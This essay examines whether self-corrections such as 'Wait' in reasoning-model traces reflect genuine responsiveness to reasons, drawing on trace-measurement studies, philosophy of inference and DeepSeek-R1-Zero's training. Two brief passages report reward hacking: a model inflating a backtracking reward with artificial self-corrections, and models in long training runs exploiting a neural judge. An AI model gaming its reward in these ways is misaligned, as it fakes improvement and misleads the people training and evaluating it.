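# Self-correction and backtracking in reasoning-model traces as evidence of responsiveness to reasons

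## Reasoning models, their traces, and the self-corrections in them

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it gives an answer. These written steps are called the model's trace, or its chain of thought. Traces often contain self-corrections, passages in which the model rejects something it has already written and replaces it. Many begin with "Wait" or "Actually" and read like a person noticing a mistake while working on paper. Researchers disagree about whether the resemblance extends beyond the wording.

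### How a model produces a trace

A language model takes in text and computes a probability for every token (a word or fragment of a word) that might come next. A program picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the end of the text and feeds the result back into the model. The model's earlier output is therefore part of its input, along with the user's question, and influences whatever follows. Earlier tokens can't be erased, so a wrong number stays in the input for the rest of the run. The model can only undo its effect by writing more text after it, such as a statement that the number is wrong.

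Writing out intermediate steps helps a language model because it can use each written result when generating every later token. In 2022 researchers found that language models did better on simple logic and mathematics problems when the prompt contained worked examples, or just an instruction to think step by step (Quanta Magazine, *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*). Reasoning models, beginning with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, write the steps without any such prompt. Their steps also differ from those of an ordinary language model, which usually follows a single approach to the end. In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) found that the traces of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, have a regular structure. The model defines the problem, works towards a first solution, and then re-explores or re-verifies that solution, often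 several times, before it answers.

The main method for producing this behaviour is reinforcement learning, in which a model makes attempts and a reward signal adjusts it towards the better ones. In outcome-based training, the reward depends only on the final answer. *CEDAR-GRPO* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026) includes a simple example among the training schemes it compares. The model makes four attempts at a problem with a known answer, and a program that checks only the answer field gives each attempt 1 if correct and 0 otherwise. Training then shifts the model's parameters to make the text of the better attempts more probable. Because the trace isn't graded, a muddled step in a successful attempt is reinforced as much as the step that solved the problem.

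Actual training methods are more mixed. DeepSeek first made a preliminary model, R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base language model, with rewards for accuracy and format. This is the model whose developers reported an "aha moment". Marjanović and colleagues describe how, for R1 itself, DeepSeek also used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given text. That text included R1-Zero's own traces, corrected by human annotators, and at a later stage about 600,000 examples of reasoning. R1's habits of self-correction could therefore come from rewards for right answers, imitation of written traces, or both.

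### Four kinds of passage

Suppose a model is asked how many pencils a school has left after buying 23 boxes of 18 and handing out 150. An invented trace might run as follows.

> There are 23 boxes of 18 pencils. 20 × 18 = 360 and 3 × 18 = 44, so the school has 404 pencils. Wait, 3 × 18 is 54, not 44. So it has 360 + 54 = 414 pencils. Handing out 150 leaves 264.

In the sentence with "Wait", the model corrects a step. It replaces a wrong product and redoes the addition, but keeps its plan of splitting 23 into 20 and 3.

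Backtracking is a larger revision, in which the model abandons an approach and returns to an earlier point. After reaching 404, the trace might have continued, "Wait, this split has gone wrong somewhere. Start again: 23 × 20 = 460, minus 46, gives 414." Here the model discards the split and every step that depended on it.

A model can also check its work and change nothing. After reaching 264, it might add, "Let me check. 264 + 150 = 414, and 414 ÷ 18 = 23. Good." Text that re-examines a first candidate answer counts as reflection whether or not the answer changes.

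Finally, a marker word can appear on its own, as in "Wait. Handing out 150 leaves 264." The word interrupts the trace, which then continues from where it was. *Understanding the Thinking Process of Reasoning Models* (2025) presents a scheme for labelling traces sentence by sentence, with a "Monitor" class reserved for short interjections that have little problem-solving content. Its example is the single word "Wait." A later version of the scheme, in *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (2025), adds that a sentence such as "Wait, the problem says..." belongs in another class because it has specific content.

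The content of a self-correction matters for judging whether the model responded to a reason. "3 × 18 is 54" counts against 404, so a reader can ask whether the model revised because of it. "Wait" alone gives no reason to revise. Checks are harder to interpret because a check that found no error looks the same in the trace as one that could never have found any.

### How researchers count them

The easiest way to measure self-corrections is to count how often phrases from a keyword list, such as "wait", "let me reconsider" or "alternatively", appear in each trace. Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, used such a list on models that predict the products of chemical reactions. They fixed the list before running their interventions, and they call it a surface measure, fit only for comparing conditions.

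A keyword count can come close to a count of one word. With the keyword list in *From Emergence to Control* (2025), "wait" made up about 97.2% of the reflections detected in DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The paper treats this as a sign that the word is a reliable indicator of reflection. That inference is weak because the figure gives only the share of hits that came from "wait" and doesn't show how many of those hits were reconsiderations rather than bare markers.

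Keyword lists also miss self-corrections that contain no keyword. If the pencil trace had gone straight from "3 × 18 = 44" to "360 + 54 = 414", it would have corrected the error without any word to mark the correction. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) therefore pairs a small, selective list with a second language model, GPT-4o-mini, which reads the whole response and judges whether it contains self-reflection, with or without the usual words. The judge removes false hits and finds implicit cases, but it still misclassifies some responses, particularly long and complex ones. *ReflCtrl* (2025) compares a keyword rule with a judge and finds that they count different units. The rule flags every keyword, while the judge marks only the step at which a stretch of reflection begins, so three uses of "wait" in one stretch count as three events under the rule and one under the judge.

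A judge works from a rubric, a set of written instructions on what to count, and rubrics differ a good deal. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) studied how well weaker models can use stronger models' traces, and they counted backtracking as one obstacle. Their rubric for mathematics lists "Wait", "But", "However" and "Hmm" as signs of backtracking, along with abrupt changes of method and returns to earlier calculations, but leaves out minor arithmetic corrections. The rubric of Salimi and colleagues is stricter about words. They instruct their judge to count an admitted error, a deliberate restart, a change of strategy or the realisation that a detail was missing, and to ignore a "However" that only introduces a contrast.

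Applied to the pencil trace and its variants, the methods come apart:

| Passage | Keyword search for "wait" | Rubric that lists "Wait" and "However" | Rubric that asks for an admitted error or a restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair of 3 × 18 | Counts | Unclear: the word counts, a minor arithmetic correction does not | Counts |
| Backtracking to a new method | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Check of 264 with no change | Does not count | Does not count | Does not count |
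| Bare "Wait." | Counts | Counts, if the judge takes the list literally | Does not count |

Oddly, the broad rubric's verdict is least certain for the plainest self-correction of the four. Other schemes classify these behaviours differently. *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) counts redoing a derivation or revisiting an assumption as a backtrack. *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (2025) classifies "wait" as reflection and "alternatively" as backtracking, so a model that says "wait" repeatedly might score zero for backtracking on the keyword list. The judge in *Critique-GRPO* (2025) counts checks and backtracks separately, and must also decide whether each behaviour contributed to a correct answer.

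Even with one rubric, exact counts of backtracking steps are unreliable. Roytburg and colleagues compared their judge with two human annotators on a sample of 60 traces. Agreement on whether a trace contained any backtracking was fairly good, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.71 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Kappa for the exact number of backtracking steps was 0.23. They note, for example, that a model suggesting four approaches in a row could be counted as backtracking four times, once, or not at all. The judge and annotators agreed better on which traces had more backtracking, with a rank correlation of 0.72.

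Comparisons within one study are therefore safer than comparisons between studies. Salimi and colleagues report an average of 0.69 backtracks per trace for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small open model, before they trained it further. Aneesh and colleagues found backtracking phrases in every trace of Qwen3-8B, another small open model. We can't tell from these two figures which model revises more, because the tasks differ, the definitions differ greatly, and one figure is an average count while the other is a share of traces.

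### Unpublished traces

All of these methods need the raw trace, which the leading developers do not release. OpenAI has withheld the raw chains of thought of its reasoning models since 2024, and Google DeepMind and Anthropic now do the same, according to Quanta Magazine. In May 2026, when an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a well-known open question in mathematics, the company published only a rewritten summary of the chain of thought. Two human experts had produced the summary with the help of another OpenAI model. Such a summary may leave out a false start or turn it into a smooth argument, and the summariser may have added any "Wait" that appears in it.

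Roytburg and colleagues left GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash out of their comparison for this reason. Most of the evidence on self-correction comes from open models such as DeepSeek-R1 and the Qwen series, whose traces anyone can read and whose parameters researchers can inspect and alter. Many of these models are small, and many are much less capable than the best commercial systems. The researchers who spoke to Quanta Magazine all accepted that failures in small open models may not carry over to the newest products. Successes in those models may not carry over either.

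### Two explanations of the same words

The correction in the pencil trace looks like someone seeing a reason because the "Wait" comes after the faulty sum, the sentence identifies the wrong product, and the next line uses the right value. A teacher who found this in a pupil's notebook would conclude that the pupil had noticed that 3 × 18 is not 44 and had changed the total for that reason.

But a model could also produce these self-corrections by imitating its training text, which includes worked solutions, forum answers and other writing in which people catch their own mistakes. A model that imitates such writing would tend to put "Wait" after a doubtful step, and a better number after "Wait". Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, takes a similar view. He told Quanta Magazine that a model only has to absorb enough examples of what the steps look like to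 mimic them on the way to a plausible result. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI disagrees, and says in the same essay that "the model is reasoning like a human would".

Some evidence suggests that the wording of self-corrections follows the training text. Aneesh and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, which used backtracking phrases in every trace, on traces from a stronger model, Kimi K3, only 11% of which contained such a phrase. Afterwards, 13% of Qwen3-8B's traces contained one, while its accuracy on the chemistry task rose from 1.2% to 31.0%. An instruction to consider alternatives then more than doubled the phrases' frequency, from 0.27 to 0.66 per 1,000 tokens, but did not improve accuracy. Salimi and colleagues chose not to reward backtracking because a model could raise its score with artificial self-corrections without reasoning any better.

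These results concern how often the phrases occur. They give much less evidence about what triggers a particular "Wait", where imitation and responsiveness are harder to distinguish than they first seem. A model that writes "Wait" after slips and not after sound steps must be sensitive to something that goes with slips. That might be the error itself, such as 3 × 18 not making 44. It might also be an odd-looking number, a long stretch without a check, or a clash between 404 and a total the model already predicts. The text could be identical in every case, and outcome-based training would reward it equally as long as the answer was right.

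A similar question arises when a user asks a model to revise a finished answer. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) examines whether the model then corrects an error or merely generates a new response influenced by the old one, and distinguishes recognising that something is wrong from producing something better. A model could produce a better answer without recognising that anything was wrong with the first. In the pencil trace, the model might have reached 414 by trying the sum again and getting luckier, with "Wait" being just the usual way to begin a new attempt.

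In *AbductionBench*, Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues (2026) treat written traces as outputs to describe, and do not claim that the traces record the computation behind the answer. This is a sensible starting point, but it leaves open the harder question of whether a revision happened because of the error. Even a full account of what caused the revision would not settle this without some view of what revising for a reason requires, which philosophers have written a good deal about.

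## What it takes to respond to a reason

Philosophers use "reason" here to mean a consideration that counts in favour of doing or believing something. The fact that 3 × 18 is 54 is a reason to revise a trace that gives the product as 44. A model conforms to this reason if it revises the product, but it responds to the reason only if it revises the product because of that fact. A model that wrote "Wait" after every tenth line and then redid the previous sum would sometimes correct the error in the pencil trace, but it would have conformed to the reason by luck.

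One way to supply the missing "because" is to require that the reason cause the revision. The philosopher Donald Davidson defended a causal view of acting for reasons, but he showed that a cause isn't enough. In his example, a climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and knows that loosening his hold would rid him of both. This desire and belief give him a reason to let go, and they unnerve him so much that his hands loosen, but he doesn't let go for that reason. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. Adding a step to the chain, such as a wish to loosen his hold, doesn't solve the problem, because that wish might unnerve him too. Davidson concluded that beliefs and desires must cause the action in the right way, but he despaired of saying what that way was.

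Suppose a reasoning model writes "Wait" and recalculates whenever its last few tokens were improbable. If it writes "3 × 18 = 44", the error causes the revision, because that text is improbable. But the model would also recalculate after a correct sum in Roman numerals, and it would miss a wrong sum that was common in its training text. The error causes the revision by being rare, much as the climber's wish loosened his grip by upsetting him. Evidence that errors cause self-corrections therefore doesn't settle whether the model responds to them as errors.

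### Reasons in other scenarios

In *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza look at the mechanism behind an action, meaning the process in the agent that produced it, and ask how that kind of mechanism would behave if the agent had different reasons. This lets them approach the problem without describing the right causal route. They wanted to explain when people are morally responsible for what they do, but one can apply the idea to language models without assuming that a model is responsible for anything.

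The account separates receptivity, the capacity to recognise reasons, from reactivity, the capacity to turn recognised reasons into choices and behaviour. A mechanism is strongly responsive if the agent would recognise and act on any sufficient reason to do otherwise, and weakly responsive if the agent would do so in at least one possible scenario. *Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility* explains that the strong version is too demanding and the weak version too easy to meet. People who knowingly give in to temptation fail the strong version, yet we still blame them. A shoplifter passes the weak version if he would have seen reason not to steal and refrained in a single scenario, even if his sensitivity to reasons is otherwise bizarre.

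Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, illustrate such a pattern with a concert ticket that you buy for $50. You would have recognised a price of $5 million as a sufficient reason not to buy it, but not a price of $6 million. Nobody could understand this as sensitivity to cost. Fischer and Ravizza therefore settle on moderate responsiveness, which combines regular receptivity with weak reactivity. The scenarios in which the agent recognises reasons must form an understandable pattern, but the agent needs to act on a recognised reason in only one of them. They defend this difference by claiming that reactivity is "all of a piece", so that a mechanism that can react to one reason can react to any.

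Todd and Tognazzini's counterexample is Tony, who recognises everyone's pain except yours as a reason not to slap them. He slaps you to amuse a friend. His receptivity is regular enough for Fischer and Ravizza, who don't require perfection, and he sometimes refrains from slapping other people because it would hurt them. On their account he is responsible for slapping you, although he could not have recognised the reason against it. They might reply that this gap makes his whole pattern of recognising reasons unintelligible. But then he isn't responsible for slapping Jessica either, even though he recognises her pain as a reason not to.

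Todd and Tognazzini consider a repair that requires anyone who can recognise one reason of a given type to be able to recognise every reason of that type. This excludes Tony, but it still allows an agent who cannot recognise any reasons of a certain type, such as those to do with pain. They conclude that the agent must at least be able to recognise the actual reason in the case at hand.

Self-correcting models could easily have gaps like Tony's. A model might catch almost every multiplication error but miss every assumption it adds to the problem. We could then infer little from its record on multiplication about how it treats assumptions. The claim about reactivity also looks doubtful for models, because a model can mark an error by writing that 3 × 18 is 54, then fail to act on the correction and carry 404 into the next line.

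### A measure of discrimination

Philosophers have to imagine what an agent would have done in other scenarios. With an open model, researchers can run the scenarios. They keep the parameters fixed, change a step in the trace and let the model continue. Because the program that picks each token usually has some randomness in it, they need many runs, and the result is a rate. A simple measure follows from Fischer and Ravizza's account:

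> discrimination = share of faulty steps the model revises − share of sound steps the model revises

In an invented example, Model A revises 80% of its faulty steps and 75% of its sound ones, so its discrimination, the difference between the two rates, is 5 percentage points. It catches most errors mainly because it habitually revises most of its steps. Model B revises 60% of its faulty steps and 5% of its sound ones, so its discrimination is 55 points. It misses more errors than Model A, but whether it revises a step depends heavily on whether the step is wrong.

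The difference between the two models is easier to see in ordinary traces, where most steps are sound. Suppose 100 steps in 1,000 are faulty. Model A revises 80 of these and 675 of the 900 sound steps, so less than 11% of its revisions are to faulty steps. Picking steps at random would give 10%. Model B revises 60 faulty steps and 45 sound ones, so 57% of its revisions are to faulty steps. Someone who read only a few successful corrections from each model could not tell the models apart.

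The difference between the two rates can mislead on its own. A model that revised 5% of faulty steps and no sound ones would score 5 points, the same as Model A, even though all its revisions were warranted. Reporting both rates along with the score helps. Splitting the results by type of error also helps, because of cases like Tony's. Model B's 60% might be an average of 95% on arithmetic slips and 25% on unsupported assumptions. Researchers should count marking an error separately from repairing it. They should not count a check that leaves a sound step unchanged as a revision, since checking a sound step can be sensible.

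The choice of sound steps matters even more. If the faulty steps all contain odd-looking numbers and the sound ones contain familiar numbers, a model that only stops at odd-looking numbers will score well. Experimenters can match the two sets for length, position and how probable the text is, but not for everything. So a high score can't show whether the model is sensitive to error itself or to something correlated with it.

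### Manifesting a competence

Ralph Wedgwood and Errol Lord have each defended accounts that deal directly with deviant causes. On their approach, a response to a reason has to manifest a disposition to treat the consideration as the reason it is. A fragile glass that breaks when dropped manifests its fragility. If a bystander instead smashes the glass with a hammer because he saw it dropped, the drop still leads to the breaking, but not through the glass's fragility. Davidson's climber is like the second case. He may well have the ability to act on his wants and beliefs, but that ability played no part when his nervousness loosened his grip on the rope.

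Lord describes the relevant disposition as know-how, the ability to use a fact as the reason it is. This requires the response to depend on whether the reason is present in each case, including cases where the same words no longer give a reason. A child who sees that it's raining and takes a coat can have this know-how without a theory of reasons, or even the word "reason".

In base 20, "18" means one twenty and eight ones, which is 28 in ordinary notation. Three times 28 is 84, or four twenties and four ones, which is written "44" in base 20. So in a problem set in base 20, "3 × 18 = 44" is correct, and there is no reason to revise it. A model that has only learned to write "Wait" after this string will revise it anyway. A model that responds to reasons should leave it alone, provided it can calculate in base 20. Otherwise it might revise the line because it is weak in an unfamiliar notation,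 which would not be evidence of how it handles ordinary products.

An obvious objection is that the account is nearly circular, since it explains responding to something as a reason by appeal to a disposition to treat it as the reason it is. Defenders can accept that they haven't reduced responding to anything simpler and still claim to have identified the climber's failure. The account also affects how experiments should be designed, because it concerns what produced a particular revision. A model with an excellent general competence might still have made that revision because of something else. Rates of revision can show that the competence exists, but to find out whether the model used it in a given passage, researchers have to intervene on that passage or on the computation behind it.

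### The taking condition and Carroll's regress

Reasoning consists of steps from some thoughts to others, and philosophers have asked what makes such a step an inference. In *What is inference?*, Boghossian (2012) describes waking up and recalling that it rained last night. He knows that if it rained, the streets are wet, so he concludes that they are wet. The step is quick and takes little attention, but he counts it as something he does. His account of inference includes what he calls the Taking Condition, which says that people who infer take their premises to support their conclusion and draw the conclusion because of that. Smithies rejects this condition in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*.

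The condition is meant to exclude steps that depend on the content of thoughts but aren't inferences. Boghossian (2018), in *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, describes a depressive who thinks "I am having so much fun" and always goes on to think that there is so much suffering in the world. His second thought depends on the content of the first, but he doesn't treat his fun as evidence of suffering, and nobody would criticise him for arguing badly. A language model might go from "= 44" to "Wait" in much the same way.

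Taking premises to support a conclusion is hard to explain, because it seems to lead to a regress that Lewis Carroll described in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895). The Tortoise accepts two premises from Euclid, (A) that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and (B) that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing. It doesn't yet accept (Z), that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles asks it to accept (C), that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise agrees, but points out that it could accept A, B and C and still not accept Z. So Achilles asks it to accept (D), that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. Some months later, Achilles has written down about a thousand steps and the Tortoise still hasn't accepted Z. If taking the premises to support the conclusion means accepting one more premise, nobody ever reaches a conclusion.

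The regress applies literally to written traces. One could add the line "If a product is wrong, replace it" to the pencil trace, and then another saying that this rule applies here. Neither line would replace the 44. Something in the model that isn't in the trace has to produce "54" from those lines. Even a complete and accurate trace therefore leaves out part of what makes a correction a response to a reason.

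Boghossian thinks he can answer the regress at both points where it threatens his view. The first is how a thinker comes to take the premises to support the conclusion. In basic cases, he argues, this comes from an intuition, not a further inference. The second is how the taking leads to the conclusion. He compares this to a tennis player who intends to play a backhand if the ball comes to the left and a forehand if it comes to the right, and who acts on this general intention without inferring what to do. In quick reasoning the taking is tacit, like a practised user's grasp of how to unlock a phone. Not everyone thinks inference requires such taking. Wright (2012) agrees with Boghossian that moving inference to the subpersonal level won't help while the Taking Condition is in force, and concludes that philosophers should drop the condition. Smithies argues that the condition can't explain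 all the knowledge we ordinarily take ourselves to gain by inference.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Inferential Transitions*, respond to the regress by arguing that the rule is built into the system's architecture. A rule is built in if, whenever the system has a representation that fits the "if" part of the rule, it produces one that fits the "then" part, other things being equal. The system doesn't need to represent the rule, so the Tortoise has no further premise to ask for.

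Responding to a reason takes more than having thoughts that accord with a rule. Someone might think "P" and "if P then Q", and then think "Q" only because the three thoughts have often occurred together. The sequence accords with modus ponens, the rule that lets us infer Q from the other two, but the rule had no role in producing it. In a real inference, the thinker arrives at Q because the rule is built into their mind and the thoughts have the right form. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum count this as implicit taking. Explicit taking also requires a disposition to think "P, therefore Q". A logician who rejects modus ponens on theoretical grounds could still draw such conclusions while refusing to endorse the step.

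In one experiment, people read a sentence of the form "If p then q" for 2.5 seconds. The experimenters then flashed "p" for 50 milliseconds, hidden between other images so that nobody consciously saw it. This gave q a measurable boost. Flashing "q" gave p no such boost, even though the opening sentence had brought both ideas to mind. An association between the two ideas should have worked in both directions, so the result suggests that people apply the rule without being aware of it. Studies of traces could use a similar design, keeping the same material and changing only what follows from what.

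Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum give another mark of inference, which is that evidence can change it. If you learned that bananas are really red and that your past experience of them was an elaborate prank, you would stop inferring that a banana is yellow. A mere association between bananas and yellow would remain, and would weaken only if you repeatedly encountered one without the other.

Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, apply this test to language models. They claim that the transitions a model makes can be changed only in ways that would change associations, and they conclude that if language models think at all, they think only by association. This argument depends heavily on how one classifies the effect of a prompt. A user can tell a model that the bananas in a story are red, and the model will often describe them as red with no change to its parameters. This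 looks like a response to evidence, but it might also be one association overriding another, and the behaviour alone doesn't show which. The paper also discusses the philosopher Cameron Buckner, who rejects a sharp line between association and inference and treats inference as a refined kind of association. On his view, showing that a model works by association would not show that it fails to infer.

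Boghossian excludes machines from his account of inference because he is interested in reasoning for which we can hold the reasoner responsible. At best, we blame a machine's designers, builders or users for its conclusions. That may be a good reason to keep the word "inference" for people, but it has no bearing on whether a model replaced 44 because 3 × 18 is 54.

The built-in rule is more useful for that question, though it is hard to apply to language models. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum require thoughts with a sentence-like structure and rules that are sensitive to that structure, and researchers disagree about whether models have either. They also allow that a mind can have a built-in rule even if interference keeps it from following the rule most of the time. For people, we have some independent idea of what interferes, such as a head injury or an overloaded memory. We have a much less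 developed idea of what interferes in models, and without one, any failure to correct an error could be explained away as interference. Whether a rule that a model learns through reward can have this role is a separate question, though Fred Dretske argued that learning can make what a state means part of the explanation of behaviour.

### Treating reasons as reasons

Tyler Burge describes a more demanding ability, critical reasoning. Critical reasoners recognize reasons as reasons, check and weigh them, and change their minds when they find the reasons inadequate. Animals and young children can reason without doing this. On the surface, a reasoning model's trace looks more like critical reasoning than most human thought does, because it contains sentences such as "Let me check whether this step is justified", which are explicitly about the model's own reasons.

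Hilary Kornblith objects that reflection doesn't bring a new kind of reliability. Reflecting on a belief produces further beliefs about it, through processes that can also go wrong. If a belief needed a check before we could trust it, the check would need one too, so at some point we have to rely on a process that nobody has checked. Whether reflection improves a belief depends on how reliable the reflection is.

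Suppose a model calculates 100 products and gets 10 wrong. If it checks each one by repeating the same calculation, it may make the same mistake in 8 of the 10 and catch only 2 errors. If it instead divides each product by one of the factors, it may catch 9. Both traces contain 100 sentences beginning "Let me check" and are equally reflective, but division is the more reliable check because its mistakes are more independent of those in the original calculation.

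Kornblith's own examples of reasoning involve no reflection. Boghossian quotes him on the frog, which snaps up a rolling pellet of birdshot as if it were a fly, and does so every time another rolls past. The piping plover, by contrast, is a small bird that pretends to have a broken wing to lure predators from its nest, but stops doing this for a particular animal once it learns that the animal is harmless. Kornblith thinks the plover is reasoning because it combines what it perceives with what it has stored, and the content of both affects what it does. Boghossian replies that this requires too little, since the depressive's thoughts also depend on their content.

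A defender of Burge can grant much of Kornblith's point about reliability. Burge uses critical reasoning to explain how people can be in charge of their beliefs, which doesn't require them to be more accurate. But this defence makes the standard harder to apply to a trace, because a model can write sentences about its reasons that don't affect what it does next. The wording of a reflection is therefore weak evidence of critical reasoning, and the evidence is stronger only if changing the reflection changes the steps that follow.

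### Three readings of a correction

A self-correction in a trace can be interpreted in at least three ways, which lead to different predictions about what happens when an experimenter changes the text.

On the learned-style reading, the model imitates its training text and writes corrections where that text usually has them, such as after a long calculation or just before an answer. An actual error in the trace has no special influence on whether the model writes a correction.

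On the second reading, answer-driven revision, the model has already predicted an answer and revises a step that conflicts with it. This is quite possible for a short problem, where a model might be able to predict the total before writing out the steps. In the pencil trace, the model would have predicted 264 and revised 44 because it leads to 254.

If revision is support-driven, the written correction gives the model's actual reason for revising a step, which is that the step doesn't follow from what precedes it. In the pencil trace, the model would be replacing 44 because 3 × 18 isn't 44, regardless of the answer it predicts.

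The discrimination measure can reveal a learned style, provided the experimenter has matched the faulty and sound steps for the cues that might trigger that style. It can't distinguish between the other two readings in an ordinary problem. If the model expects the correct answer, a faulty step usually conflicts with that answer and also doesn't follow from earlier steps. A model that revised steps only because they conflicted with its expected answer could therefore revise 60% of faulty steps and 5% of sound ones, the same as a model that checked each step.

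To separate them, an experimenter has to change one thing at a time:

| Change to the pencil trace | Learned style | Answer-driven revision | Support-driven revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace 44 with the correct 54 and adjust the total | About as many revisions as before | Few revisions, if the model expects 264 | Few revisions |
| Insert two errors that cancel out: 20 × 18 = 350 and 3 × 18 = 64, total 414 | Depends on the cues | Few revisions, since the total is right | Revises both products |
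| Reword the error: "three eighteens make forty-four" | May change a good deal | Little change | Little change |
| Keep 44, but lead the model to expect 254 | Little change | Leaves 44 alone | Revises 44 |
| Use the correct 54, but lead the model to expect 254 | Little change | Revises a sound step | Leaves 54 alone |

Answer-driven and support-driven revision give opposite results in the two rows about the expected answer, 254. When the trace contains 44, the faulty step leads to 254, so answer-driven revision leaves it unchanged. When the trace contains 54, the sound step leads to 264, which conflicts with the expected answer, so answer-driven revision should make the trace worse. Support-driven revision should correct the 44 and keep the 54.

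These predictions are about tendencies. Rewording an error can make it harder to spot, so a model that checks each step may still miss "forty-four" more often than "44". Telling a model to expect 254 also gives it some evidence, since a user who suggests an answer might know it. A sensible reasoner would therefore recheck the sound steps and then keep 54, so the experimenter needs to record whether the step changed, not just whether the model rechecked it.

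Answer-driven revision can also be responsive to reasons. A pupil whose result differs from the one at the back of the book has a good reason to look for a mistake. Likewise, if a model can reliably predict the total, a clash between the predicted and calculated totals is a reason to doubt the calculation. But the clash counts equally against every step that led to the calculated total, so it doesn't show where the mistake is. The trace gives a more specific reason, that 3 × 18 is 54. If the clash alone caused the revision, the model may have responded to a reason, but not the one in the trace.

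Different readings could also be correct for different passages from the same model. The model might check a single multiplication directly, rely on an expected answer in a long derivation, and begin both kinds of correction with "Wait" because corrections in its training text began that way. An average over all its self-corrections would then describe none of them well.

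## DeepSeek-R1-Zero and the origin of the self-correcting habit

On the learned-style reading, a model learns to correct itself from text in which people correct themselves. R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained before R1, looked like a counterexample. DeepSeek gave it no worked solutions to copy during its reasoning training, but it still began to question its own steps. If self-correction appeared only once reward favoured it, imitation would be a poor explanation for it.

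### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

DeepSeek released the first version of its report, *DeepSeek-R1*, in January 2025, and Nature published a revised version that September. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model, meaning one that has only learned to continue text. Developers usually then train a base model on written demonstrations of good answers. DeepSeek skipped this stage because its researchers suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover, and because they thought written answers often leave out explicit reflection and checking.

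DeepSeek gave R1-Zero a short template with instructions to write its reasoning first and its answer second, each inside its own pair of tags. The template didn't mention checking or revising. Programs then scored each attempt by fixed rules. An accuracy reward depended on whether a mathematical answer matched the known one, or whether code passed a set of tests. A format reward, with equal weight, depended on whether the model had used the tags. DeepSeek didn't use another neural network to judge the reasoning, because models in long training runs learn to exploit a judge's weaknesses.

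Each training step used 32 questions, with 16 attempts at each. The training algorithm, GRPO, scored each attempt relative to the others at the same question. Training ran for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million attempts.

The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised it to 86.7%. The January version gave 71.0% instead of 77.9%, according to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025). On the hardest problems in MATH, a standard set of competition problems, accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%. Traces grew steadily over the same period, from hundreds of tokens to thousands.

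### The "aha moment"

The most famous evidence from R1-Zero is an excerpt from a trace by an intermediate version of the model. The problem is to find the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x, where a is greater than 1. The model squares both sides twice and reaches x⁴ − 2ax² − x + (a² − a) = 0. After a gap in the printed text, the trace continues, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." The model then proposes to re-evaluate the solution step by step, returns to the original equation and squares both sides as before. The excerpt ends where the model considers squaring them again.

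The algebra before the gap is correct. But there was good reason to be careful, because squaring both sides of an equation can introduce solutions that the original doesn't have. If a is 3, the new equation has four real solutions (1, −2 and approximately 2.30 and −1.30), but only 1 solves the original. A model that added up all four would get 0 instead of 1.

A self-correction that included this reason would be good evidence of responsiveness. The excerpt contains no reason for stopping, and it ends before the model has revised anything. The model may have made an error in the missing text, or found one later. The excerpt shows only a marker word, a comment about the marker, and the beginning of a check.

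DeepSeek's description of the aha moment also changed. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) reproduces the January wording, in which the model learns to give a problem more thinking time by re-evaluating its work. The later version describes a sudden increase in the use of the word "wait" during reflections, which is easier to measure but is a claim about vocabulary.

The supplement to the Nature paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), gives counts of reflective words in R1-Zero's output during training. Three people drew up the list of words, which included "wait", "mistake", "however", "but", "verify", "wrong" and "check". The total count rose five- to sevenfold during training. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. DeepSeek's researchers concluded that the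 model learns different forms of reflection at specific stages of its development.

Both results may simply reflect longer responses. The five- to sevenfold rise is in the raw count of reflective words, and longer responses contain more words of every kind. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* compares the responses of V3-Base and R1-Zero to the same MATH problems. Average length grew about eightfold, from 621 to 4,965 characters for correct responses and from 1,039 to 8,206 for incorrect ones. DeepSeek counted words in a different set of responses, so we can't divide one figure by the other, but reflective words may have become no more common per line of text.

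The spikes in "wait" began close to a change in the training set-up. DeepSeek cut off each attempt at 32,768 tokens until step 8,200, then doubled the limit. Its researchers report that accuracy and response length both jumped at that point. Attempts that would previously have been cut off could now reach an answer and earn a reward, which may have made long traces full of "wait" more likely to be rewarded. The timing is too close to treat the spikes as a stage that the model reached by itself.

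### Self-reflection in base models

DeepSeek had shown that reflective words became more frequent, but not that they were new. Other researchers had already found them in the small base models used to reproduce R1-Zero, but hadn't tested V3-Base. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* tested V3-Base on 500 MATH problems with R1-Zero's template, and looked for self-reflection using keywords and a language-model judge. V3-Base already produced a fair amount of it, as did nearly all the other base models tested.

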